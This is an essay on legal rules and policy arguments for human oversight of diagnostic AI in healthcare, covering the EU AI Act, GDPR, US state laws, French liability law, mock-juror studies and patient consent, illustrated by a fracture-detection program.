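Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires manufacturers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act does not require a human to make a diagnosis. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current wording, as amended in July 2026.

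The person in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

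The manufacturer can build these measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For the fracture program, the manufacturer might mark the area of a possible fracture, show how likely the finding is to be correct, and warn that the program often misses fractures in certain small bones.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to enable users to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust machines. Such a clause is unusual in legislation, but it requires little. A manufacturer could plausibly comply with a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course, and a doctor who knows about the bias may still over-trust the product. The article would do more if it required evidence that users catch the product's errors.

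The same article is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and asylum. The Act has no comparable clause for diagnosis, so it does not necessarily require even one person to check an X-ray.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the hospital, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the manufacturer and the authorities. "Necessary support" might cover time,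 and a doctor with forty patients waiting could argue that she had none. But the hospital remains free to organise its own staff, so the Act sets no number of radiologists or maximum number of images per hour that she could cite.

The amendments of July 2026 also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations formerly had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient knowledge of it, but now they must take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, justifies the change by citing the burden on firms, particularly smaller ones. The stricter training requirement in article 26 remains but does not yet apply.

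### Which medical software, and from when

Under the AI Act, a medical program is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if an independent body must assess it before sale. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), joint guidance for manufacturers, applies this rule to the existing risk classes for devices. According to the table reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells, devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, and most devices in class I are not. Software that informs diagnosis generally belongs in class IIa or above, so the fracture program is high-risk.

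This category excludes devices that a hospital develops for its own use, according to Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge*. That exemption is awkward because a hospital's own fracture-detection program can miss a fracture as easily as a commercial one and probably has fewer users to notice its errors. Software that only drafts consultation notes is usually not a medical device, so articles 14 and 26 would not normally cover it either.

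The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before a large part of the original rules would have begun to apply. The high-risk rules will now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, and to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

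The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a fracture program in early 2028 and then leaves it unchanged could therefore stay outside articles 14 and 26 indefinitely, which gives it a reason not to improve the program. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If public hospitals do not count as "public authorities" for this purpose, the program could remain exempt there as well as in private clinics.

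The content of the rules could change before they apply. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where medical device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit the Act's corresponding duties. The duties it may limit include those in article 14, on design for oversight, but not those in article 26, on the hospital's use of the system.

On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted for a larger change, moving medical devices to a section of the AI Act in which very few of its articles apply directly, the trade publication Medical Device Network reported. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted device law and the AI Act to apply side by side, and its position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. But the dispute continues over another bill. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed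 as high-risk* (2026) explains that the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law would make the device rules the primary framework. Parliament aims to vote on its position on that proposal in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026).

That bill could affect the human guarantee. For products already in the lighter section, the AI Act generally requires the Commission to take the design requirements, including article 14, into account when it writes later technical rules. Article 26 is not among those requirements. If medical devices moved there on the same terms, EU law might still require manufacturers to make oversight possible but no longer require hospitals to assign anyone to it. The human guarantee would then depend more on French rules about the professional's role.

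### Telling the patient

Under article 26 of the AI Act, organisations that use a system listed in Annex III to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. Annex III includes software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for health services, and software that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance. It does not include diagnostic devices as such. From December 2027, a man with a sore wrist must therefore be told that software ranked him in the waiting room, but EU law will not require anyone to tell him that software was used to look for a fracture. In France, article L. 4001-3 requires that he be told this too.

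Article 86 follows the same division. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision rests on an Annex III system and has serious effects that the person considers harmful. A patient who waited six hours because of a low urgency score could ask for this explanation, but a patient whose fracture the program missed could not. Legislators did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so a hospital could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then.

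Since August 2026, article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers a hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions about a plaster cast. It does not require that patients be told about the fracture program, which interacts only with staff.

Italy's law is shorter and broader. Article 7 gives the person concerned a right to be informed that AI technologies are in use, and this right is not limited to devices or listed uses. The article does not specify when the person must be informed or what the information must include, so a poster at the entrance might satisfy it.

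California's AB 3030, also in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the start of a letter, throughout an online chat, and at both the beginning and the end of an audio message. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt.

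California's duty to notify patients does not apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. California thus treats notice as a substitute for human review, whereas French law keeps the duty to inform however carefully the doctor works. California's approach has some merit, because a doctor who has checked every line has adopted the message as her own, and patients would soon ignore a warning on every message. But the law sets no standard for the review, so a provider who skims a message for three seconds can leave out the notice and the instructions for reaching a human, even though the patient would find the warning most useful in that case. Since January 2026 another Californian law, AB 489, has prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the advice when none is.

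Texas has two overlapping disclosure rules. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within their licence and review the records it creates to the state medical board's standards. They must also tell their patients that they use it, and human review does not remove this duty. HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, requires providers who use AI in care to tell the patient by the day that care begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. A doctor in Dallas using the same program to examine the same wrist would therefore have to mention the software, but could probably do so after the examination if the department was overwhelmed.

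Texas also penalizes failure to inform patients. Under SB 1188, penalties range from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for a deliberate one committed for financial gain. HB 149 gives offenders 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can seek a penalty. A hospital can start informing new patients within that period, but it would be too late for patients already treated to ask questions before their care.

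### Consent, refusal and permission to automate

None of these laws requires a patient's consent before a doctor uses AI to help read an X-ray. Their provisions on consent cover only narrower situations, and the effect of consent differs among them.

Under the GDPR, explicit consent can make a fully automated decision lawful, but Illinois forbids AI therapy even if the client consents. Illinois does require written consent before a therapist uses AI for supporting tasks in sessions that are recorded or transcribed, and the client must first be told what the AI will do. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The requirement resembles the French rule on recording a patient's voice, but it comes from a law written for AI.

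An Italian law requires parental consent before children under fourteen can access AI technologies. This would more clearly affect a child's use of a health chatbot than a radiologist's use of software on the child's scan. The same law relaxes consent requirements for research. Public and non-profit bodies, and private bodies working with them, can reuse health data without direct identifiers to develop medical AI. They need no further consent if they first post a general notice on a website. The regulator can block such a project within 30 days of being notified.

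The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, approaches the subject through the relationship between patient and doctor. Its Oviedo Convention of 1997, which binds France, allows an intervention in the health field only after free and informed consent, but does not specify what the patient must be told about the tools used in a diagnosis. The organisation's non-binding 2024 report on AI in health care examines the patient-doctor relationship under the convention's principles of autonomy, professional standards, control over health data and fair access. A 2021 report for the organisation by the Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt, also non-binding, proposed standards of intelligibility for informed consent and a public register of medical AI systems. A register would let a patient look up the fracture program before an accident, but it would be more useful to journalists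 and patients' associations than to someone who needs emergency care.

None of these laws gives patients a right to refuse the algorithm and still receive the care. The AI Act provides for the person overseeing a system to decide not to use it in a particular case, but gives the patient no such power. The GDPR comes closest. It lets a patient demand human intervention if software alone made the decision under one of the exceptions, but not if a doctor followed the software after a brief look, because officially a human has already intervened.

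EU law leaves national parliaments room to permit autonomous medical AI. A statute can authorise automated decisions based on health data for reasons of substantial public interest, if it protects the patient's rights. In SCHUFA the CJEU held that these protections must include at least sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, data security, and the right to obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. France could therefore authorise screening in which nobody rereads the images that software has cleared. HAS and CNIL called for a public debate on this possibility. But any woman whose mammogram the software had cleared would have to be able to ask for a human to look at it. The savings would depend on how many women asked, which is hard to predict. Utah has instead permitted AI-issued prescription renewals only in a supervised pilot.

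### The rules side by side

| Law | Human decision | Notice to patient | Consent | Right to refuse AI | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, article 22 | Required, with exceptions | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Explicit consent can lift the ban | Human intervention after a permitted automated decision | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| AI Act, diagnostic devices (August 2028) | No, but oversight must be possible and assigned | No | No | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
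| AI Act, listed uses such as triage (December 2027) | No, but oversight must be possible and assigned | Yes, with a right to explanation | No | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breach of the oversight and notice duties |
| Italy, law 132, article 7 | Yes, by a doctor | Yes | No | No | None in the article |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, to deny, delay or modify care | No individual notice | No | No | Regulatory penalties; wilful breach by a health plan can be a crime |
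| California AB 3030 | No | Yes, unless a licensed or certified provider reviews the message | No | No, but instructions for reaching a human | Action by licensing authorities |
| Texas SB 1188 and HB 149 | Review of AI-created records | Yes | No | No | Up to $250,000 under SB 1188 |
| Illinois therapy law | Yes, by a licensed professional | Yes, as part of consent | Written, for AI support in recorded or transcribed sessions | Yes, for that use | Up to $10,000 per violation |

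## Arguments for and against compulsory human intervention

Italy's law reserves the decision for a doctor but does not specify what the doctor should add to it. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers seldom specify this. They list nine roles that a person might play. The person may correct errors, act as a backstop when the system breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or answer for the result. The person may also be there to show that somebody did something, to slow the process down, to keep a job, or to link the system to the people who use it.

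The doctor in the wrist case could be good at one of these roles, such as explaining a result to the man, and bad at another, such as spotting a faint fracture. Crootof and colleagues warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both.

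### Catching errors

The most familiar argument for a compulsory check is that a doctor should check every result because the program makes mistakes. The doctor has evidence that the program lacks, such as the tender spot and the man's account of his fall, and can use it to correct some mistakes before they cause harm.

Crootof and colleagues describe a case from Michigan, where a computer system accused people of benefit fraud without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The difference is large, but the two groups of cases may not have been alike, and a review that leaves nearly half of the accusations false is a poor safeguard.

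The argument also leaves out the correct results that a reviewer changes for the worse. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the program gets a share *e* of its results wrong. The doctor catches and corrects a share *d* of those errors, but she also wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct results. The errors that remain are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

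Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If the AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a fraction d of its errors but replaces a fraction f of its correct answers with wrong ones, then review removes errors in a fraction ed of cases and adds them in a fraction (1 − e)f. Review therefore helps only if ed > (1 − e)f, which is equivalent to e > f/(d + f).

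If a doctor catches half of the program's errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct results (f = 0.02), her review reduces errors only when the program's own error rate is above a threshold of about 3.8%. If the program errs on 5% of 10,000 films, she corrects 250 of its 500 errors and adds 190 of her own, so the error rate falls to 4.4%. If a better program errs on only 2% and she works just as carefully, she corrects 100 of its 200 errors but adds 196, so the rate rises to about 3.0%.

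These values are invented, and only experiments on clinicians can supply real ones. Still, they suggest that overruling fewer correct results would help more than catching more errors. If she caught 75% of errors instead of 50%, her review would still make the better program's results worse. If she still caught 50% but wrongly overruled only 0.5% of correct results, her review would lower the error rate from 2% to about 1.5%.

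The formula's biggest simplification is that it counts all errors equally. Suppose the 100 errors the doctor corrects are missed fractures and the 196 she adds are needless splints. Her review is worthwhile if a missed fracture is at least about twice as bad as a needless splint, and most people would probably consider it worse than that. The formula also uses one value of d for every error, but the doctor often misses the same faint fractures as the program, so the errors that survive her review may be the hardest for anyone to notice later. Nor does the formula account for whether anyone is accountable for the errors that remain.

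#### Can reviewers do the job?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He argues that these policies do not deliver the protection they promise, because a compulsory check protects people only if reviewers can reliably tell good results from bad ones, and most research finds that they can't.

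According to Green, human reviewers sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes override them when they should not. Police in London judged matches from a face recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and detained more people as a result. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Agencies also give their staff an awkward task when they ask them to check an algorithm that was adopted because it predicts better than they do.

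Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, police forces and welfare agencies, and it applies imperfectly to an emergency department. A judge who departs from a risk score may be considering factors the score omits, and it can be hard to establish whether the judge was right. A doctor who suspects a broken wrist can press on it again or order a scan, and the hospital can usually find out within weeks whether the bone was broken. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the output. His evidence is a good reason to distrust untested human checks, but it does not establish that no check can work.

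#### When the program does better alone

A harder objection concerns programs so accurate that human review adds more errors than it removes. Review is meant to protect patients from errors, but in these cases it harms some patients for whom the program alone would have been right. The duty to review should therefore lapse for any task where this is true.

Defenders can reasonably ask for a demanding comparison before they accept this. The hospital should measure errors in its own patients, weight them by severity, and compare the program with the best available form of review rather than with a tired doctor clicking through a list. A program that does better alone on average may still do badly with children or old fractures, and a reviewer might be worth keeping for those cases. If a program passes all these tests, the argument from errors favours removing the reviewer, and anyone who still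 wants one must justify it by some other role the reviewer plays.

### Reasons, care and a fallback

One argument for compulsory human intervention is based on a doctor's duty to the patient. On this view, a decision about a patient's body should come from someone who can understand what it means for the patient's life and explain it to them. An AI program that detects fractures can do neither, so a person must decide.

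Crootof and colleagues object that if nobody knows how the program reached its result, the doctor's explanation of it may be only a rationalisation. She can honestly explain her own decision only if she has made one. The argument therefore supports a doctor who forms her own view of the case, but not one who merely confirms the program's result. Its premise about explanation is also weaker than it was a few years ago, because chatbots now produce fluent explanations. The remaining claim is that a patient deserves to have someone understand his situation. Many people find this compelling, but it is difficult to prove to those who don't.

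Human involvement may make a decision easier to accept. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data influenced their answers far more. But acceptance is an uncertain benefit, since a patient may accept a wrong result more readily because a doctor delivered it.

The argument from the care relationship starts from a different premise, that good care includes attention from a person who takes responsibility for the patient, whatever effect that attention has on the diagnosis. Handing decisions to software removes occasions for that attention, so medicine should keep people in those decisions. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar split in arguments about dignity. Some people hold that a human touch makes a decision more humane in itself, while others value it because a person can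 consider individual circumstances or hear an objection.

The doctor-patient relationship does not obviously require the doctor to reread the film. If the program handled the image reliably, she could spend the two minutes a compulsory check takes talking to the patient, although the hospital could use that time to see someone else instead. If the relationship is what matters, a rule guaranteeing time with a doctor would protect it more directly than a rule about validating results.

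There is also a practical case for keeping people involved. When software fails because of a network outage, a cyberattack or a faulty update, the hospital needs staff who can read X-rays unaided. Staff keep that skill only by using it, so they should continue to read X-rays even when the program is accurate.

Checking every result may not prepare doctors for an outage, because checking an answer on the screen is different practice from finding one. Green notes that automating part of a task can erode people's skills and make the remaining part harder, and researchers have begun to measure this loss of skill in endoscopy. A hospital worried about outages would do better to schedule regular sessions in which doctors read films with the program switched off, and to rehearse an actual failure. Those sessions would take far less time than checking every result.

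### Weak systems and scarce doctors

According to Green, the duty of human intervention may do harm. Officials and the public become willing to accept a flawed algorithm when they believe a person will catch its errors. If the person cannot catch them, the duty has lowered the standard for the algorithm without providing an effective safeguard.

Requiring human intervention can let the makers of a system blame its users for its errors. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false face recognition match. The police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time but blamed the arrest on sloppy investigation. The companies behind the system blamed its operators. A manufacturer of medical software could likewise respond to complaints about missed fractures by saying that a doctor is supposed to check every X-ray.

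Unlike Detroit's system, medical devices need a CE mark, and a hospital can refuse to buy a bad one. A legislature can require both strong evidence that the program works and a human check. But lawmakers may settle for requiring a doctor's signature, because that rule costs the state nothing to enact, while testing whether a program works takes money and years.

Compulsory review burdens hospitals and, where doctors are scarce, patients. If a radiologist needs two minutes to check a film and a group of small hospitals takes 300 films in a night, the checks require ten hours of a radiologist's time. If the hospitals can't find those hours, patients wait, travel, or go home without a reading. A good program would have served many of them better than no reading, so compulsory review restricts access to care where software could help most.

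Comparing the program's reading with no reading at all is fair for a patient in pain tonight. It is a less reliable guide to policy, because the shortage depends partly on how many radiologists a country trains and where it pays them to work. An exemption for hospitals without radiologists might remove the pressure to recruit any, and rural patients would then depend permanently on software while patients in cities still had a specialist. One compromise is to let the emergency doctor act on the program's result at night and have a radiologist read all the films the next morning. A specialist would then check every patient's films without making anyone wait, though a few patients would already have gone home with an undetected fracture.

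### Someone to answer for harm

Many people who doubt that doctors can catch an AI program's errors still want a doctor to make the decision, so that a person answers for it if it injures someone. A program cannot apologise, lose a licence or pay damages. If no doctor decides, the manufacturer, the hospital and the people who supplied the data may each avoid responsibility.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human intervention can go wrong because the operator nearest to an automated system may be blamed for its failure, even though that person had little control over it. The operator then protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

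One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

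The emergency doctor could end up in a similar position. She clicked "confirm", but other people chose the program, set its threshold, decided that no radiologist would work at night, and left her with more patients than one doctor could manage. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on how human oversight of AI fails, finds that the causes are often outside the human's control, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility without making that person a scapegoat. The argument against compulsory review is then that it exposes the doctor to blame, as the last person who could have stopped the error, without giving her control over its causes.

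This is a serious objection to the duty as hospitals might apply it, but legislators can partly answer it. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The doctor on a crowded night has the power and some of the information, but perhaps not the time. A law could hold the hospital responsible for errors she had no fair chance to catch, which would keep someone accountable and give the hospital a reason to staff the department properly.

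### Liability in France

French law already spreads liability more widely than the crumple zone metaphor suggests. Under article L. 1142-1 of the public health code, professionals and hospitals are liable for harm from diagnosis or care only if they were at fault, except where a health product was defective. In a public hospital, the patient normally claims against the hospital, not the doctor, unless the doctor's misconduct was so serious that it falls outside her duties. The doctor may still face disciplinary or criminal proceedings and lose her colleagues' respect. A doctor in private practice is personally liable and carries insurance.

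A wrong diagnosis is not in itself a fault. The patient must prove that the doctor fell short of careful practice and that this caused the injury, and courts usually appoint a medical expert. Article R. 4127-33 of the same code requires a doctor to take the time a diagnosis needs, use the most suitable scientific methods as far as possible, and seek help where appropriate. A lawyer could cite that article against a doctor who ignored a good program or one who relied on it alone.

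| Program displays | Doctor's decision | Claim based on fault | Claim against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No fracture", wrongly | Follows it and sends the man home | Likely to succeed if she ignored the tender spot or never opened the film | Possible, if the program was defective |
| "Fracture", correctly | Overrules it and sends him home | Likely to succeed if she had no good reason to disagree | None, since the program was right |
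| "Fracture", wrongly | Follows it and operates | Possible, if a careful surgeon would have confirmed the finding first | Possible, if the program was defective |
| "No fracture", correctly | Overrules it and applies a splint | Unlikely, since a precaution with little harm is easy to defend | None, since the program was right |

Neither following nor overruling the program automatically protects the doctor. Her protection depends on whether a careful colleague would accept her reasons, given what she knew at the time. If the program displayed "fracture" and she disagreed without asking for a second reading, the expert will want to know why.

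#### The manufacturer's liability

Producers, unlike doctors, are liable without fault. Legal 500's *Legal Landscapes* explains that a claimant under articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the French civil code must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect, so a missed fracture is not necessarily a defect. A program that misses one fracture in twenty may be performing as its manufacturer stated. The man would have a better case if the program missed far more than that, or if the manufacturer knew it performed badly on certain bones and gave no warning.

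The European Union's *Directive (UE) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on which these articles rest. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024). The older rules still govern products sold before then, so they generally cover a fracture program the hospital bought in 2024.

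For later products the patient's position improves considerably. Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, a report for the Paris bar, sets out the main changes:

- The directive expressly covers software and its updates, and the manufacturer stays liable for changes under its control after the sale.
- A court can order either side to disclose relevant evidence if the other makes a sufficiently supported request. A patient could ask for the program's test results.
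- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely.

The presumption about safety requirements could support human oversight once article 14 of the AI Act applies to medical devices. A patient might then argue that a program should be presumed defective because its design prevented effective oversight. Courts will also consider a product's ability to learn after its sale, as the French deputy Houlié notes in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, a written question to the justice minister. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries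 but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

The directive does not replace claims against a careless doctor or hospital. Existing French law also provides that a doctor's contribution to the injury does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer of a defective program therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that the doctor should have checked the film, although it may try to recover part of the compensation from the hospital. This is perhaps the best legal protection against a moral crumple zone, but it applies only where the patient can establish a defect. For ordinary errors within the program's stated accuracy, the doctor's conduct again comes under scrutiny.

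In the Marzouk judgment of 2003, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held public hospitals liable without fault when a health product or device they use fails. It is unclear whether judges would treat a missed fracture as such a failure.

France must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It had taken no legislative steps by the end of 2025, according to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, but in January 2026 the justice ministry sent the Paris bar a draft for comment. Kowalski criticised the draft for not explicitly covering companies that make a software component of another product, which matters if the fracture program is a module in another company's imaging platform. If a country misses the deadline, patients normally can't rely on the directive against a private company, but courts must interpret existing law in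 line with it as far as possible.

No EU law makes it easier to prove that a doctor or hospital was at fault when AI is involved. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers there are divided over whether to bring such rules back.

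### Whom mock jurors blame

Few lawsuits over medical AI have reached a judgment, so researchers have studied hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans judged radiologists accused of missing an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist overlooked a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

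These judgments were less harsh when participants were told how reliable the AI was. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, compared with a third of those told how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

*How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports a later experiment with 282 mock jurors in which the order of work also mattered. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it once before seeing the result and again afterwards. The second reading did not help the patient, so jurors were evidently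 crediting the radiologist's effort.

In treatment cases, people also consider whether the doctor followed customary practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a scenario in which a dose of chemotherapy had harmed a cancer patient. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times higher, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor most reasonable for accepting advice to give the standard dose and least reasonable for rejecting that advice.

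Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German hospital doctors. In the American sample, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 on a seven-point scale of reasonableness if the AI had recommended that dose, and 5.03 if it had recommended the non-standard dose. A doctor who gave the non-standard dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it had not. Agreeing with the AI therefore raised the score by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. The overall penalty for rejecting the AI's advice to give the standard dose had shrunk from 1.9 points in the 2020 data to 0.7 in 2023.

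The German doctors' responses are the best evidence for France, where courts also rely on medical experts. These doctors were generally more lenient than the public, but they also judged a doctor less reasonable for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. Only 248 of them remained in the analysis, all from academic hospitals, and they considered a single written case. An expert in a real court case would read the whole file and question the doctor. Nobody has yet run the experiment with French experts.

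If these reactions carry over to real cases, they work against the purpose of compulsory review. A doctor who agrees with the program risks little blame even when both are wrong, while one who rejects a correct warning risks much more. Grayson Baird, who worked on the experiment with two readings, told Penn State Health News that such pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing and leave patients with the anxiety and cost of unnecessary tests. In the error formula, pressure to agree lowers both d and f. If both reach zero, the final error rate is e, and the hospital is paying for a review that has no effect on the results.

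### Other ways to supervise

On HAS and CNIL's reading of French law, the following arrangements can only supplement the individual check unless Parliament changes the rules.

Having a panel reread a sample of films takes far less specialist time than reviewing every film, and the panel can work without patients waiting. However, it is slow to detect problems. Suppose the program clears 1,000 films a month and misses a fracture in 20 of them. A panel that rereads 50 of the cleared films at random would find one missed fracture on average, but in about one month in three it would find none. If an update doubled the program's misses, the panel would still have roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding none that month. Larger samples, or samples weighted towards difficult films, would help the panel detect problems sooner.

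Reviewing only the uncertain cases directs doctors to where they are most useful. If the program with a 2% error rate marks 2,000 of 10,000 films as uncertain, and 160 of its 200 errors are on those films, then with the same values of d and f as before, a doctor who reviews only those films corrects 80 errors and adds about 37. That leaves 157 errors, compared with 200 under no review and 296 under full review.

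This result depends entirely on how well the program identifies the cases that are difficult for it. If it misreads a certain kind of fracture with high confidence, nobody will look at those films. The doctor may also become too ready to find a fracture once she knows every film she receives is doubtful. A hospital that chose this arrangement would therefore need to mix in some films the program rated as clear, to keep her judgment steady and to find errors the program did not flag.

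Certification moves the main human decision to before the algorithm is used. Green proposes a similar process for government agencies. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. A hospital following this process would test the program alone, the doctors alone and both together on the same films before deciding who should check what.

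Green accepts mostly or wholly automated decisions where a task needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. Finding a fracture on an X-ray may come close to meeting those conditions, but deciding whether to splint the wrist of a man who lives alone and needs both hands for his work requires considerable discretion. During the same visit, a hospital might therefore automate the first step but should leave the second to a doctor.

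Certification also has a weakness, because it approves an error rate in advance. If a program clears X-rays on its own and misses fractures at the certified rate, it is probably not defective, so patients whose fractures it missed could claim against neither a doctor nor the manufacturer. They would need something like the public compensation that HAS and CNIL raised as a possibility for automated screening.

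## What a patient can consent to when an algorithm guides care

If a certified program misses a fracture and nobody is legally at fault, a hospital might argue that the patient had accepted the risk, but patients can accept a risk only if someone has told them about it. American lawyers have examined in some detail how much a doctor must tell a patient, and whether the doctor must disclose the use of AI.

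### The legal test of disclosure

American states are split roughly evenly between two tests for what a doctor must disclose. Some require what a reasonable doctor would tell the patient in similar circumstances, while others require what a reasonable patient would want to know. Under the second test, the doctor must disclose any "material" fact, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding on the treatment. A federal appeals court set out this test in 1972, in the case of a young man whose surgeon had not warned him that a back operation could paralyse him.

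Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, applies both tests to the case of a man with prostate cancer. His doctor recommends removing the prostate instead of monitoring the tumour, and explains the risks of incontinence and erectile dysfunction. She does not tell him that her recommendation comes from a program that analysed his age, the size of his tumour and his medical record.

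Cohen, a Harvard law professor, concludes that a doctor who uses an AI program without telling the patient has probably broken no rule, whether the test is what a reasonable doctor would disclose or what a reasonable patient would want to know. Doctors base recommendations on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients, and no court expects them to list all these sources. If the program is another such source, neither test requires the doctor to mention it. Courts also tend to treat agreement to a treatment as covering the tools that normally go with it. One held that doctors needed no special consent to use forceps during a delivery.

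Other comparisons favour disclosure. In New Jersey, a man who had chosen a particular urologist could sue after the urologist's partners operated on him instead. If a doctor automatically adopts a program's output, her patient has arguably received a substitute too. But most of these cases concern surgery, and some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures. California's supreme court held that a doctor must disclose a research or financial interest that may affect his judgement. The doctor in that case had planned to develop a cell line from a patient's spleen. A hospital that tuned a program to recommend cheaper care would raise a similar worry.

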